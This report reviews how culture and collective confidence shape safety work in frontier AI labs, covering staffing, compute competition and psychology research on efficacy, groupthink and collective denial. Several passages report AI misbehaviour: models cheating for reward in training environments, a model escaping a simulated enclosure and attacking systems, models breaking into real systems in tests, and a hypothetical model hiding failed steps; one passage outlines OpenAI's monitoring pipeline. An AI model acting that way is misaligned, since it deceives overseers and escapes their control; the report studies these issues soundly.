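# How organisational culture and collective belief shape safety work inside frontier AI labs

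## Safety work in frontier labs, and what is meant by culture and collective efficacy

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety work is what their employees do to find, measure and reduce the dangers of the lab's own models. It includes researching alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend and to stay responsive to human control), testing for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons, building safeguards against misuse, and helping decide whether a model is fit for release. The job is unusual because some of the problems may not be solved in time, and some of the best findings cost the employer money.

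Whether people persist with safety work depends partly on their shared beliefs about whether they can succeed. Psychologists have studied such beliefs in ordinary teams for decades, and safety researchers have studied the habits of hospitals, factories and space agencies. The question is how much these beliefs, and the culture around them, affect whether safety work in a frontier lab continues after a setback and under commercial pressure.

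### Who does the work and what comes of it

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Zico Kolter, the board member who chairs the company's safety committee. He gave the figure in the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). A safety systems team builds guardrails and runs evaluations, a preparedness team handles the company's policy on severe risks, an alignment team helps to train the models, and a model policy team writes the document that sets out how they should behave. Other teams carry out investigations. Two earlier groups, for "superalignment" and "AGI readiness", no longer exist, but Kolter said that other teams do some of their research. Anthropic divides the work differently. Its *Research* page lists one team that studies how models work internally, another that studies their risks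 and how to keep them harmless, a third that studies how people use AI, and a "Frontier Red Team" that analyses what the newest models could mean for the world.

These groups are small relative to their companies. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column by Olson (2026), compared the investment in safety roles to a rounding error. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the column's figures as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. The number is rough because, as Mentat points out, nobody has defined what it counts, and an engineer who secures the computers on which models train might or might not be included. Staff also move into safety work from other roles. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic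 was reassigning more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after dozens had already moved. The reassignment of those 100 or more employees is equivalent to more than a quarter of the column's total for all four companies.

Much of what safety staff produce is documents and software. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* publishes research posts and describes audits of models before release and tools that automatically test a model's behaviour across many invented situations. Labs also publish a safety report with each major model. Most have a safety framework, which is a policy on which capabilities require particular safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework.

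Other safety work runs continuously while models train. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity, so a few people must decide whether to stop expensive work.

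### Where it competes with product work

Safety staff and product staff draw on the same computing power. At OpenAI, researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, disputed this and said that long-term research still takes the majority of its computing power. These accounts concern how OpenAI rations computing power for research in general, and do not establish how much safety teams receive. OpenAI does estimate that one safety measure, its monitoring, uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

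Staff are also scarce, and safety work can draw them away from product development. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, from April 2026, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set criteria for their return. Its product teams paused most new features.

Safety work also needs time before launch, though some of it can start early. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, before the final training run begins, labs work out their risk scenarios, their limits and the safeguards they expect to need. But measuring the model's actual abilities and letting testers search freely for dangers no one predicted require the model itself, or something close to it. That work therefore falls during training and in the stretch before release, when a delay hurts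 most. In 2025, AI professionals described intensifying development timelines to CNBC (*AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, carried by NBC Los Angeles). In April of that year, OpenAI released a model although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off", a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

Safety work can depend on capability work as well as compete with it. *The Checklist*, an older essay from Anthropic's safety side, argues that the company's ability to do safety research depends largely on its access to frontier technology, so a failed training run would hurt the safety researchers too. Safety researchers who accept this argument have a professional reason to want the next model built.

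### Why it tests persistence

It is hard to give anyone credit for good safety work, because its result is often an accident that does not happen, whereas a new product has a launch date and sales figures. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic overhauled its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including some that let a model earn its reward by cheating. The company later wrote that its investment in this kind of quality control "may have prevented more severe alignment incidents".

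Its researchers then took the unusual step of testing what kind of accident the repairs might have prevented. They trained a large model on 80 environments that invited cheating, then put it through simulated cybersecurity tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other simulated systems, while several of the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that bad environments can do harm, but it doesn't show how many accidents were averted by the people who spent their spring on repairs. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

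Feedback also comes late and can be wrong. Anthropic did not notice until late in training that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to cheat on tasks. More recently, human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use. Someone in safety work can therefore be right for a long time without visible results.

Safety work can also be unwelcome when it succeeds, because it may delay a launch and hurt colleagues and shareholders, whereas a product team's good work usually brings the launch closer. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff saw signs of cheating in a model under training, and the company discarded three days of the run and resumed from an earlier point. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of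 "costly delays" less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut.

### Culture, climate and confidence

An organisation's *culture* is the set of values and habits that its members share and that newcomers pick up without instruction. In some offices, for example, nobody goes home before the boss does, though no rule forbids it. *Safety culture* is the part of culture that concerns danger. Where it is strong, roofers clip on a harness even for a two-minute job with no foreman in sight, rather than only when an inspector visits. *Safety climate* is narrower and more changeable. It is how much priority employees currently think safety really gets, and researchers usually measure it by survey. Warehouse staff surveyed in the week before Christmas may say that getting the lorries out matters most, even if there are "safety first" posters on the walls.

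*Collective efficacy*, which many studies call team efficacy, is a group's shared belief that it can carry out a specific task, such as a school kitchen crew's belief that it can serve 400 lunches by noon. *Group potency* is general confidence across tasks, such as the crew's belief that it could cope with whatever came up, from a wedding to a broken oven. A crew with high potency may still have low efficacy for a particular task, such as baking bread. The idea of efficacy comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura, whose theory treats it as a cause of effort and persistence.

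*Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that members can admit errors and raise doubts without being punished or humiliated. In a pharmacy that has it, a trainee who misreads a label says so at once. Psychological safety need not involve physical danger. It also differs from confidence in the team's ability, because people may speak freely in a team they all consider incompetent.

For safety work, it is important to distinguish efficacy, the belief that "we can do this", from an *outcome expectation*, the belief that doing it will change anything. A tenants' committee may be certain that it can write an accurate report on the fire risks in its building, but equally certain that the landlord will ignore the report. The committee may well give up, and a course in report writing would not help. Similarly, a team of testers in a lab may be able to find a flaw but doubt that the finding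 will affect the launch.

### Four beliefs that "confidence" runs together

In a frontier lab, "confidence" can refer to at least four different beliefs. The division is this report's own and is not standard in psychology.

*Confidence in building* is the shared belief that the organisation can make more capable systems. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September 2026 that around 2017 the company "deeply internalized" the idea that more computing power brings more machine intelligence. Chen told the Irish Times that the company had "never been more confident" in its research plan.

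*Confidence in solving* is the shared belief that the organisation can make those systems safe. It need not rise with confidence in building. The same chief scientist worried that "no one is prepared" for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Amodei (2026) sounds more hopeful in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing "I believe it is possible to build AI safely" and promising that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But believing that safe AI is possible is weaker than believing that a particular company will manage it on its present schedule.

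*Confidence in being heard* is an outcome expectation, the shared belief that safety findings will change what the company does. It is easy to confuse with psychological safety, but a tester can be thanked warmly for a report and still see the launch go ahead unchanged. Incidents such as OpenAI's release of the model that felt "off" could plausibly lower this confidence, while a rule that a team must pause an activity unless it can rule out danger within half an hour could raise it if people see the rule used.

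*Confidence in being the better company* is the shared belief that one's own lab is more responsible than its rivals. Amodei's essay sets out a reasoned version, the "Race to the Top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and so pushes its competitors to copy its practices. Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports a cruder version among some Anthropic staff, who in his paraphrase expect to "muddle through" because they are better at operations than the others. Because the belief only compares a lab with its rivals, it can be true even if the lab is not careful enough.

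Nearly all of these are statements by executives, written for the public. They show that the beliefs exist and differ, but not how widely staff share them.

To see why the difference matters, suppose two teams of model testers at two imaginary labs rate their agreement with four statements from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

| Statement | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Our company can build the next model | 4.7 | 3.0 |
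| Our company can make it safe | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| If we report a serious flaw, the launch will move | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| We are more responsible than our rivals | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Three weeks before launch, a tester on each team notices that the model sometimes hides a failed step from the user. Both teams know how to confirm this, but it would take five days and a lot of computing power. Team A expects the launch to go ahead whatever it finds, so it writes two sentences about the problem in a shared document and returns to its checklist. Team B asks for five days to confirm the problem.

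Calling Team A's culture "confident" would be accurate for the first and last statements but not for the third, which determined what happened to the finding. A visitor might still describe it that way, because people there are cheerful, admire their company, meet their deadlines and raise few objections. The description also suggests the wrong remedy. A speech about how talented everyone is might raise the scores that are already high, but Team A would benefit more from seeing a launch moved because a tester found something. The average score is no more useful than the description, since it is the same for both teams. Whether real teams behave like these two is an empirical question.

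That evidence comes from several fields of research and from the labs themselves. Psychologists have developed theories of how shared confidence works, used surveys to relate it to team performance, and followed it over time with experiments and repeated measurements. Safety researchers have studied who speaks up about danger in hazardous industries, and others have studied the people responsible for safety and ethics in technology companies. The evidence from the labs consists of testimony from current and former staff, records of company decisions, and ratings by outside assessors. There appears to be no published study that measures collective efficacy inside a frontier lab, so the measurements of shared belief come from other workplaces.

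## Theories of how shared confidence affects effort, persistence and caution

Psychologists and economists disagree about what confidence does to people at work. Those who follow Albert Bandura expect it to keep a group going after a failure. Their critics expect confident people to try less hard, to overlook alternatives, or to explain bad news away.

This section compares the theories using a hypothetical team of five in a frontier lab. The team has been building a detector for five months, meant to show when a model is hiding a mistake. On the lab's newest model, the detector misses 40 of the 100 hidden mistakes the team planted. Training of the next model starts in ten weeks. The team can repair the detector, try another method or move on to other work. It must also decide how strongly to warn the colleagues who were relying on the detector.

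### Why confident people persist

Bandura's theory came out of the treatment of phobias. In *Self-efficacy*, Bandura (1977) argued that very different treatments all work by raising the patient's *self-efficacy*, the conviction of being able to do what a situation demands. The stronger this conviction, the more likely people are to attempt something hard, the more effort they put in, and the longer they persist when it goes badly.

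People draw the conviction from four sources. The strongest is their own past success. Patients who handled the thing they feared improved more than patients who only imagined handling it. The other three are seeing others succeed, encouragement from other people, and their own bodily state, since a pounding heart feels like a sign of not coping. For the detector team, the equivalents would be earlier detectors that worked, another lab's success with a similar problem, encouragement from a manager, and the team's mood after the bad result.

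Goals connect confidence to persistence. In Bandura's account, people set a standard, compare their results with it, and work to close any gap that bothers them. Once they reach the standard, they often raise it. A confident team would therefore aim to catch 95 of the 100 planted mistakes rather than 70, and might still be working towards that goal in week eight.

Repeated failures lower self-efficacy, especially when they come early. An occasional failure does less harm after a run of successes, and overcoming one through hard work can even make people more persistent. If a team's first three detectors worked and the fourth failed, Bandura's theory predicts that the team will repair it. If the failed detector was the team's first project, the theory predicts that some members will become discouraged, and that a small, visibly successful repair will help them more than a rousing speech.

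Bandura argued that confidence affects effort and persistence when people have the skills for the task and a reason to do it. If the detector team doubts that it will be heard, it may have no reason to do the work, even if it feels capable.

The theory's origin also limits where it applies. Bandura was writing about activities that are "subjectively threatening but in fact relatively safe", such as handling a harmless snake. Patients who persist with these discover that they had exaggerated the danger, so persistence usually helps them. It won't necessarily help people trying to catch deception in a model more capable than the last one. They may be unable to solve the problem in ten weeks, and a team that sticks with a hopeless method loses time it could have spent on a better one.

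Bandura later extended the idea from individuals to groups, assuming that a group's belief in itself works much as a person's does. *Efficacy-Performance Spirals* (Lindsley, Brass and Thomas, 1995) describes how confidence and performance can repeatedly raise or lower each other, so a small change at the start can grow with every round. These *spirals* can occur in a person, a group or a whole organisation. In a downward spiral, the detector team might react to its failure by planning a more modest test, learn little from it, feel less able, and plan an even more modest one.

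A spiral need not continue, since people who do badly often change their method and recover. It also depends on feedback, which in safety work is often poor. A detector that raises no alarms looks like a success whether the model is honest or the detector is missing its dishonesty. A team could therefore spend months in an upward spiral of confidence based only on the absence of alarms.

### Why confident people may ease off

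The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver starts from control theory, the study of systems that regulate themselves by correcting their own errors. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with its setting and runs the heating until the two match. Vancouver thinks people pursue goals in roughly this way. They work to close the gap between where they are and where they want to be, and stop when they think they have closed it. Very confident people see the gap as smaller than it is, so they may stop too soon.

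Vancouver also distrusted the usual evidence for Bandura's theory, that confident people tend to perform better than less confident ones. The difference may arise only because past success made them confident. *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance* (Vancouver, Thompson and Williams, 2001) instead followed the same 56 students through repeated rounds of Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden colour code from clues. When students felt more confident than usual, they tended to do worse in the next round. Vancouver's explanation was that players who felt sure of themselves did not think the clues through.

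In a second study, with 185 students, confidence was associated with better performance when the researchers set a difficult goal. The two results are compatible because confidence affects both whether people take on a goal and how much time or effort they then put into it. Beck and Schmidt (2018), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, describe a later experiment by Vancouver and two colleagues that separates these decisions. Players had three minutes to click on as many moving squares as they could. Before each square appeared, they learned its size and chose how long to spend on it, from zero to ten seconds. They skipped smaller squares more often, but when they did attempt a small square, they gave it more time than a large one.

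If the detector team were very confident, it would take on the repair and allow two weeks for it, but it might not check the result on a second model, so the quality of the repair would be at risk. With little confidence, the team might drop the project, but it would check more if it carried on.

Beck and Schmidt add that confident people reduce their effort mainly when time is short, as it is here, and that this can be sensible. Each extra day on a task usually achieves less than the one before and takes time from other work. If the team finishes its repair a week early and uses the week to test the model for another danger, the lab may be safer, but the team's confidence has done harm if the detector needed that week.

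Bandura and Locke (2003), in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, replied that people not only close gaps but also open new ones by setting themselves fresh challenges. Bandura and Locke cited nine meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, as evidence that confidence improves performance. Bandura later objected that Mastermind is a guessing game whose rounds do not build on one another, so players have nothing to learn. Vancouver, in *Response to Bandura*, answered that players differed reliably in skill, which luck cannot explain, and that the method of breaking a code stays the same even when the code changes. He judged fifteen of twenty objections by Bandura wholly or mostly false and the other five true but trivial.

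Vancouver's argument is stronger on the statistics, because pooled studies that compare different people cannot refute a claim about the same person at different times. Yeo and Neal (2006), in *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance*, also found the negative link within individuals practising an air traffic control task, which is harder to dismiss as guesswork than Mastermind. But a round of Mastermind is short and doesn't affect anyone's career, so these experiments are weak evidence about whether people persist after a five-month project fails.

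The two sides of the debate over whether confidence helps or harms performance disagree less than they seem to. Bandura (1982), in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, already accepted that some self-doubt helps people while they prepare, though it hurts them while they perform. Vancouver and Purl (2017), in *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance*, built a computer model of a person choosing and pursuing goals, in which confidence can raise performance, lower it or make no difference. The benefit arises when the person chooses a goal, and the harm arises when they pursue it. Much of safety work is preparation in Bandura's sense, because designing a good test largely means imagining how it could mislead. A confident team is probably most likely to do too little work at this stage.

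### Overconfident groups

The players Vancouver studied each decided alone how hard to think. A team also has to agree on a plan, and members who trust one another's judgement may agree too early.

In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term *groupthink* to explain what he thought had gone wrong in American decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out his model, which begins with a close-knit group. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group has little contact with outsiders, if its leader announces a preference, if it lacks orderly procedures, or if its members come from similar backgrounds. Stress, including the low self-esteem that follows a recent failure, also raises the risk. Members then care more about agreement than accuracy. They feel invulnerable and morally right, keep their doubts to themselves,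 put pressure on dissenters and shield the group from unwelcome facts. They end up considering few options, ignoring the risks of the one they choose, and making no plan in case it fails.

Janis's groupthink model has done badly in tests. Janis relied on case studies of decisions whose outcomes he already knew, and a researcher who knows that a decision ended in disaster will usually find some of the symptoms. Laboratory studies have given the model less support. Aldag and Fuller recount a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, who found that groups suggested more solutions under an open-minded leader. Whether the members already knew each other made no such difference, although Janis thought groupthink impossible without a close-knit group. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes a 2000 study in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions. Park found support for two of them and significant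 results in the opposite direction for seven.

Whyte (1998), in *Recasting Janis's Groupthink Model*, kept much of the groupthink pattern but attributed it to collective efficacy that exceeds what the group can actually do. Members become less watchful and more willing to take risks. They may also come to see all their options as losses, and people tend to gamble to avoid a loss. Discussion then pushes the group further in the direction it was already leaning, until it agrees on something that will probably fail. For example, if the detector team has promised everyone a 95% catch rate, it may regard 75% as a defeat, although that would be a real improvement on 60%. It may then stake its ten weeks on an untried method that could reach 95% or produce nothing.

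Janis would worry about a team that has just failed, because failure damages members' self-esteem and makes them cling to agreement. On Whyte's account, failure could help a team by lowering its confidence to match its ability. Whyte would worry instead about a team that stays just as confident after failing, which is also the team Bandura would expect to persist.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a confident team is resilient or deluded, because judging that a group's confidence exceeds its capability requires measuring the capability. That is easy enough for a crew of bricklayers, but nobody can yet do it for a team trying to make a future AI system safe. Without such a measure, observers may be tempted to call confidence excessive whenever a project fails. The theory can then explain any failure afterwards without having predicted it.

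Goncalo, Polman and Maslach (2010), in *Can Confidence Come Too Soon?*, made Whyte's idea easier to test. Early in a project, it is useful for a group to argue about who will do what, how and by when, but a group that is already confident may skip those arguments. Early confidence also has little basis, since the group has no results yet. Goncalo and colleagues suggested that members may base it on something as superficial as whether their new colleagues resemble them in age, sex or race. On this view, the detector team's mistake may date from its first month, when everyone liked the plan and nobody asked how they would know if it wasn't working. The same risk would apply to any new teams that Anthropic formed from the staff it reassigned to safety work.

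### Denial that spreads

People can also ignore bad news that they understand. Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) shows mathematically how a whole group could come to do this even though each member acts sensibly from their own point of view.

In the model, each member of a joint project chooses whether to put in effort (1) or not (0). Effort has a cost, c. Each member's eventual payoff is

θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others]

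Here θ is the value of the project and α is the weight of a member's own effort. The smaller α is, the more each member's outcome depends on colleagues. Everyone receives the same news about the project. If the news is good, which happens with probability q, θ takes a positive value, θH. If it is bad, θ takes a lower value, θL, which may be negative. If θL is negative, further work does harm.

Members also enjoy hope and suffer dread while they wait for the outcome, and s measures how much these feelings count. This gives them a reason to forget bad news or explain it away, but then they go on working when they should have stopped. They cannot fool themselves completely, because people who habitually deny bad news know that they do it and trust their own optimism a little less.

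When θL, the project's return in the bad state, is negative, one member's denial makes denial more attractive to the others. Colleagues in denial keep pushing a harmful project, which makes the truth worse and more painful to face. When θL is positive, their misplaced optimism still does some good, so the truth is less bad and easier to accept. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle and uses it to distinguish harmful groupthink from useful morale.

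Suppose that four people are preparing a launch when a test reveals a serious flaw. Let θH = 1, θL = −2, q = 0.9, α = 0.25, c = 0.1 and s = 0.5. Assume too that future payoffs count as much as present ones and that denial takes no effort in itself. Bénabou's equations then give one member these payoffs:

| | The other three face the news | The other three deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Face the news | 0 | −2.25 |
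| Deny it | −0.10 | −1.75 |

In either column, this member loses 0.60 by denying the news: 0.10 in wasted effort and 0.50 in damage that the effort does to the member's own payoff. The emotional benefit of denial depends on what the others do. If they face the news, work stops and there is nothing to dread, so denial brings only a hope worth 0.50, which is less than the loss. If they deny the news, work goes on, and a realist expects to lose 1.50 and suffers a further 0.75 in dread. Denial replaces that dread with a hope worth 0.35, a gain of 1.10, which is more than the loss.

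Both patterns therefore sustain themselves. Four realists have no reason to start pretending, and four deniers have no reason to stop, although each of them would be better off if all four faced the news (0 instead of −1.75). In general, there is some range of s in which both patterns can last if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left side reflects the ordinary temptation to think well of a project, and the right side reflects the harm caused by other people's denial. In this example, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 1.5.

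Bénabou concludes that the ventures most prone to collective denial combine a new and complex technology with a good chance of profit and a small chance of disaster. Frontier labs fit that description closely. Denial is also more likely among people who cannot easily leave, or whose savings and reputations depend on the outcome. Safety researchers should therefore find it easier to face bad news if they could work elsewhere, and harder if they own a lot of company stock.

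Attitudes also tend to spread downwards. Workers can lose their jobs because of a manager's misjudgement, but one worker's misjudgement does the manager little harm, so workers have more reason to adopt the manager's view of reality than the manager has to adopt theirs. The team's reaction to the detector's failure would then depend on what the people above them do. If those people postpone the training run, the team can safely admit that the detector doesn't work. If they carry on as planned, the team will be somewhat tempted to decide that 60 out of 100 is quite good.

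A group in denial about bad news may turn on anyone who brings it up again, because once people have committed themselves, the news only spoils their mood. Bénabou therefore favours protecting dissenters before anybody knows what they will say. If members expect bad news to resurface anyway, they gain less by suppressing it.

The model proves only that sensible people could behave this way. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied such motivated beliefs across a firm or market, and relied on case studies and official inquiries for support. The result also depends on the numbers chosen. If s were 0.2 instead of 0.5, all four people in the example would face the news whatever the others did.

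### How researchers decide that a group shares a belief

Researchers testing these theories on teams normally measure what a team believes by asking its members one at a time. A single rating agreed in a meeting is a poor substitute, because senior people can sway it. "I can do my part of the repair" and "our team can repair the detector" express different beliefs, and asking about the team works better when people depend closely on each other's work. Bandura complained in 1977 that many researchers who thought they were measuring people's sense of mastery were instead measuring hope, wishful thinking and faith in the therapist. A survey that asked lab employees whether AI will turn out well would repeat this mistake.

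Researchers usually average the individual ratings, but first they check that the members agree. A common measure of agreement is

rWG = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected from random answers)

Variance measures how widely the ratings spread around their average. It is the sum of the squared distances from the average, divided by the number of ratings minus one. If people picked at random from a five-point scale, the expected variance would be 2. The agreement index rWG is 1 when everyone gives the same rating and 0 when the ratings are as scattered as random ones.

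Suppose the five members of the detector team rate the statement "we can repair this in ten weeks" at 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3. The average is 4, the squared distances from it add up to 2, and the variance is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. That makes rWG 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, and by a common rule of thumb anything above about 0.70 counts as agreement. If the ratings are instead 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1, the average is still 4, but the squared distances add up to 12, the variance is 3, and rWG is −0.5. Researchers usually treat a negative value as zero, which means no agreement.

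The team with the scattered ratings consists of four optimists and one person who thinks the repair is impossible, so it would be misleading to call the team confident. If that person designed the test that the detector failed, the 1 may be the most informative of the five ratings. Chan (1998) distinguished five ways of building a group measure from individual ones, including one that studies the spread of opinion itself. For safety teams, the spread may often be more useful to know than the average.

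The index depends heavily on what counts as a random answer. Many people avoid the bottom of a rating scale. If random answers would fall only on the top three points, the expected variance is about 0.67 instead of 2, and the ratings 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 give an rWG of 0.25 instead of 0.75. The index also can't be used to tell why people agree. If the members of a team had talked one another into denial, or were afraid to give a low score, they might all answer 5, which would give the maximum rWG of 1.

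## Correlational studies of confident teams

On average, confident teams perform better than doubtful ones. Researchers have found this many times by asking members how capable they think their team is, measuring the team's performance, and calculating the correlation between the two across teams. A correlation of 0 means that confidence doesn't help predict performance, and a correlation of 1 means that the two always rise together. But a correlation can't show whether confidence caused the performance, and few of these researchers checked whether teams kept going after a failure.

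### How strong the link is

*A meta-analysis of team-efficacy, potency, and performance* (Gully, Incalcaterra and colleagues, 2002) pooled 256 results from 67 studies. Performance had a corrected correlation of 0.41 with team efficacy and 0.37 with group potency.

The correction is for imprecise measurement. A short questionnaire captures a team's confidence only roughly, a supervisor's rating captures its performance only roughly, and this noise hides part of any real relationship. Researchers usually estimate what they would have found with perfect measures as follows:

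corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the confidence measure × reliability of the performance measure)

A reliability of 1 means that a measure has no random error. If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for random error would raise an observed correlation of 0.33 to 0.33 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.41.

A correlation of 0.41 between team confidence and performance means that differences in confidence are associated with about 17% of the variance in performance (0.41 squared). If both follow a bell curve, about 63 of every 100 teams with above-average confidence also perform above average, compared with 50 if confidence and performance were unrelated.

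Stajkovic, Lee and Nyberg (2009), in *Collective Efficacy, Group Potency, and Group Performance*, pooled 96 studies of 6,128 groups and found a slightly weaker correlation of 0.35, or about 12% of the variance. Researchers, including Dizon, Lei and colleagues (2026) in *Do Students’ Motivation Influence Interprofessional Competencies?*, still use both figures as benchmarks. Some newer meta-analyses are narrower. Sahli Lozano, Wicki and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of Collective Teacher Efficacy’s relationships with outcomes*, cover teachers. *Self-efficacy and nontask performance at work* (2025), which covers individuals, reports a correlation of 0.45 between people's confidence in themselves and useful work beyond their job description, such as helping colleagues and voicing concerns.

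Confidence matters more when people need one another to do the work. In the analysis by Gully and colleagues, the correlation for team efficacy was 0.45 when members depended heavily on each other and 0.34 when they depended on each other less. *Do They Do What They Believe They Can?* (Gibson, 1998) found a wider gap among 71 nursing teams in the United States and Indonesia, with correlations of 0.53 for the more interdependent teams and 0.21 for the others, the latter too weak to distinguish from zero. When nurses work separately, the quality of care depends on each nurse's own skill, so their beliefs about the team matter less. A safety team that builds and tests one detector together is more like the interdependent nursing teams than five researchers writing separate papers would be.

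General confidence seems to matter mainly because it feeds confidence about specific tasks. Stajkovic and colleagues found that group potency (a team's general confidence) had a correlation of 0.65 with collective efficacy (its confidence about a specific task) and 0.29 with performance. Efficacy had a correlation of 0.35 with performance. If potency were related to performance only through efficacy, its correlation with performance should be about 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.23, which is fairly close to 0.29. Their fuller statistical test also favoured this explanation. General confidence among a lab's staff may therefore do little for its safety work unless they also believe they can do the particular safety task they are working on.

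The correlation between confidence and performance also depends on how researchers measure a team's confidence. Stajkovic and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 when researchers averaged members' separate ratings and 0.45 when each group discussed the question and agreed on a rating. This counts in favour of group ratings, despite the risk that senior people will sway them. Discussion may pool what different members know about the team's abilities.

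### Clear tasks and unclear ones

Gibson also tested whether confidence is a worse guide to performance when it is unclear what good work would look like. In a two-hour business simulation, 60 groups of students in the United States and Hong Kong each ran a division of an imaginary glass company. Half the groups got a stable business, four defined sets of problems and memos that set out the relevant facts. The others got a fast-changing business, a vague instruction to revise policies, and memos that buried the important facts among other matters. After 90 minutes, each group discussed how certain it was that it could reach various levels of effectiveness. Trained observers later rated the groups from videotapes and from the plans they wrote.

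The correlation between confidence and effectiveness was 0.35 when the task was clear and −0.09, or practically nothing, when it was unclear. Groups with the unclear task did worse but were not significantly less confident.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Students also rated the two tasks as similarly uncertain, with averages of 3.50 for the unclear one and 3.28 for the clear one. A bigger contrast between the tasks might have produced a bigger difference between the correlations. Gibson cites an earlier study of schoolteachers by Parker that found a similar pattern. Teachers' shared confidence correlated with their pupils' achievement in mathematics, but not in reading or language arts, where it is harder to say what good teaching consists of.

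In much safety work, nobody knows which approach will succeed. For example, nobody knows which research will make a much more capable model honest, although a team can know exactly how to test whether a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent. A team's confidence could therefore predict fairly well how the testing will go without predicting how the research will go.

### Whether confident teams keep going

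Most studies of confident teams measure results and assume that persistence helped to produce them. Mattingsdal, Aandal and colleagues (2023), in *From peacetime to war*, measured something closer to persistence. They had 69 pairs of Norwegian police and military commanders each run a simulated national headquarters during 36 attacks by a hostile state, the first 12 in peacetime and the other 24 in war. For each attack, the pair decided which forces to send and how freely they could act. Two experts, a retired general and a police chief, scored the decisions without knowing who had made them.

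The researchers expected confident pairs to perform better. Before the simulation, each pair discussed and rated its ability to do things like assign tasks across organisational boundaries. These ratings were almost uncorrelated with performance in the war phase (0.08) and with persistence (−0.03). More persistent pairs did worse (−0.61), and the link remained after the researchers allowed for the pairs' peacetime performance, confidence and whether they came from the police, the military or both.

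However, the study measured persistence by the number of troops committed and the freedom they had to use force. The researchers had predicted that too much persistence would be harmful because it could escalate the conflict. A pair that turned down a mission scored zero for persistence, even if the experts thought the decision was excellent. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether a confident team will return to a problem it previously failed to solve. It does show that committing more resources to a task can be a sign of poor judgement. On a similar measure, a safety team would score higher for running a badly designed test on ten times as many computers.

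Helping an overloaded colleague is another kind of effort that confidence might encourage. In *Does Backing Up Behavior Explain the Efficacy–Performance Relationship in Teams?*, Porter, Gogus and Yu (2011) had 104 teams of four students defend an imaginary airspace. In each team, one member had tanks, one had helicopters, one had jets and one had reconnaissance planes. At some point, each member faced more enemy aircraft and vehicles than one person could handle. The computer counted how often teammates dealt with intruders outside their own area.

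Teams that were more confident beforehand gave slightly more help (a correlation of 0.19) and performed slightly better (0.22), while helping was strongly correlated with performance (0.67). Once the researchers accounted for helping, the remaining link between confidence and performance was small and no longer statistically significant. Porter and colleagues conclude that confident teams do better largely because their members help one another more. That is plausible, but the link between confidence and helping is weak, and with only 104 teams, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.37.

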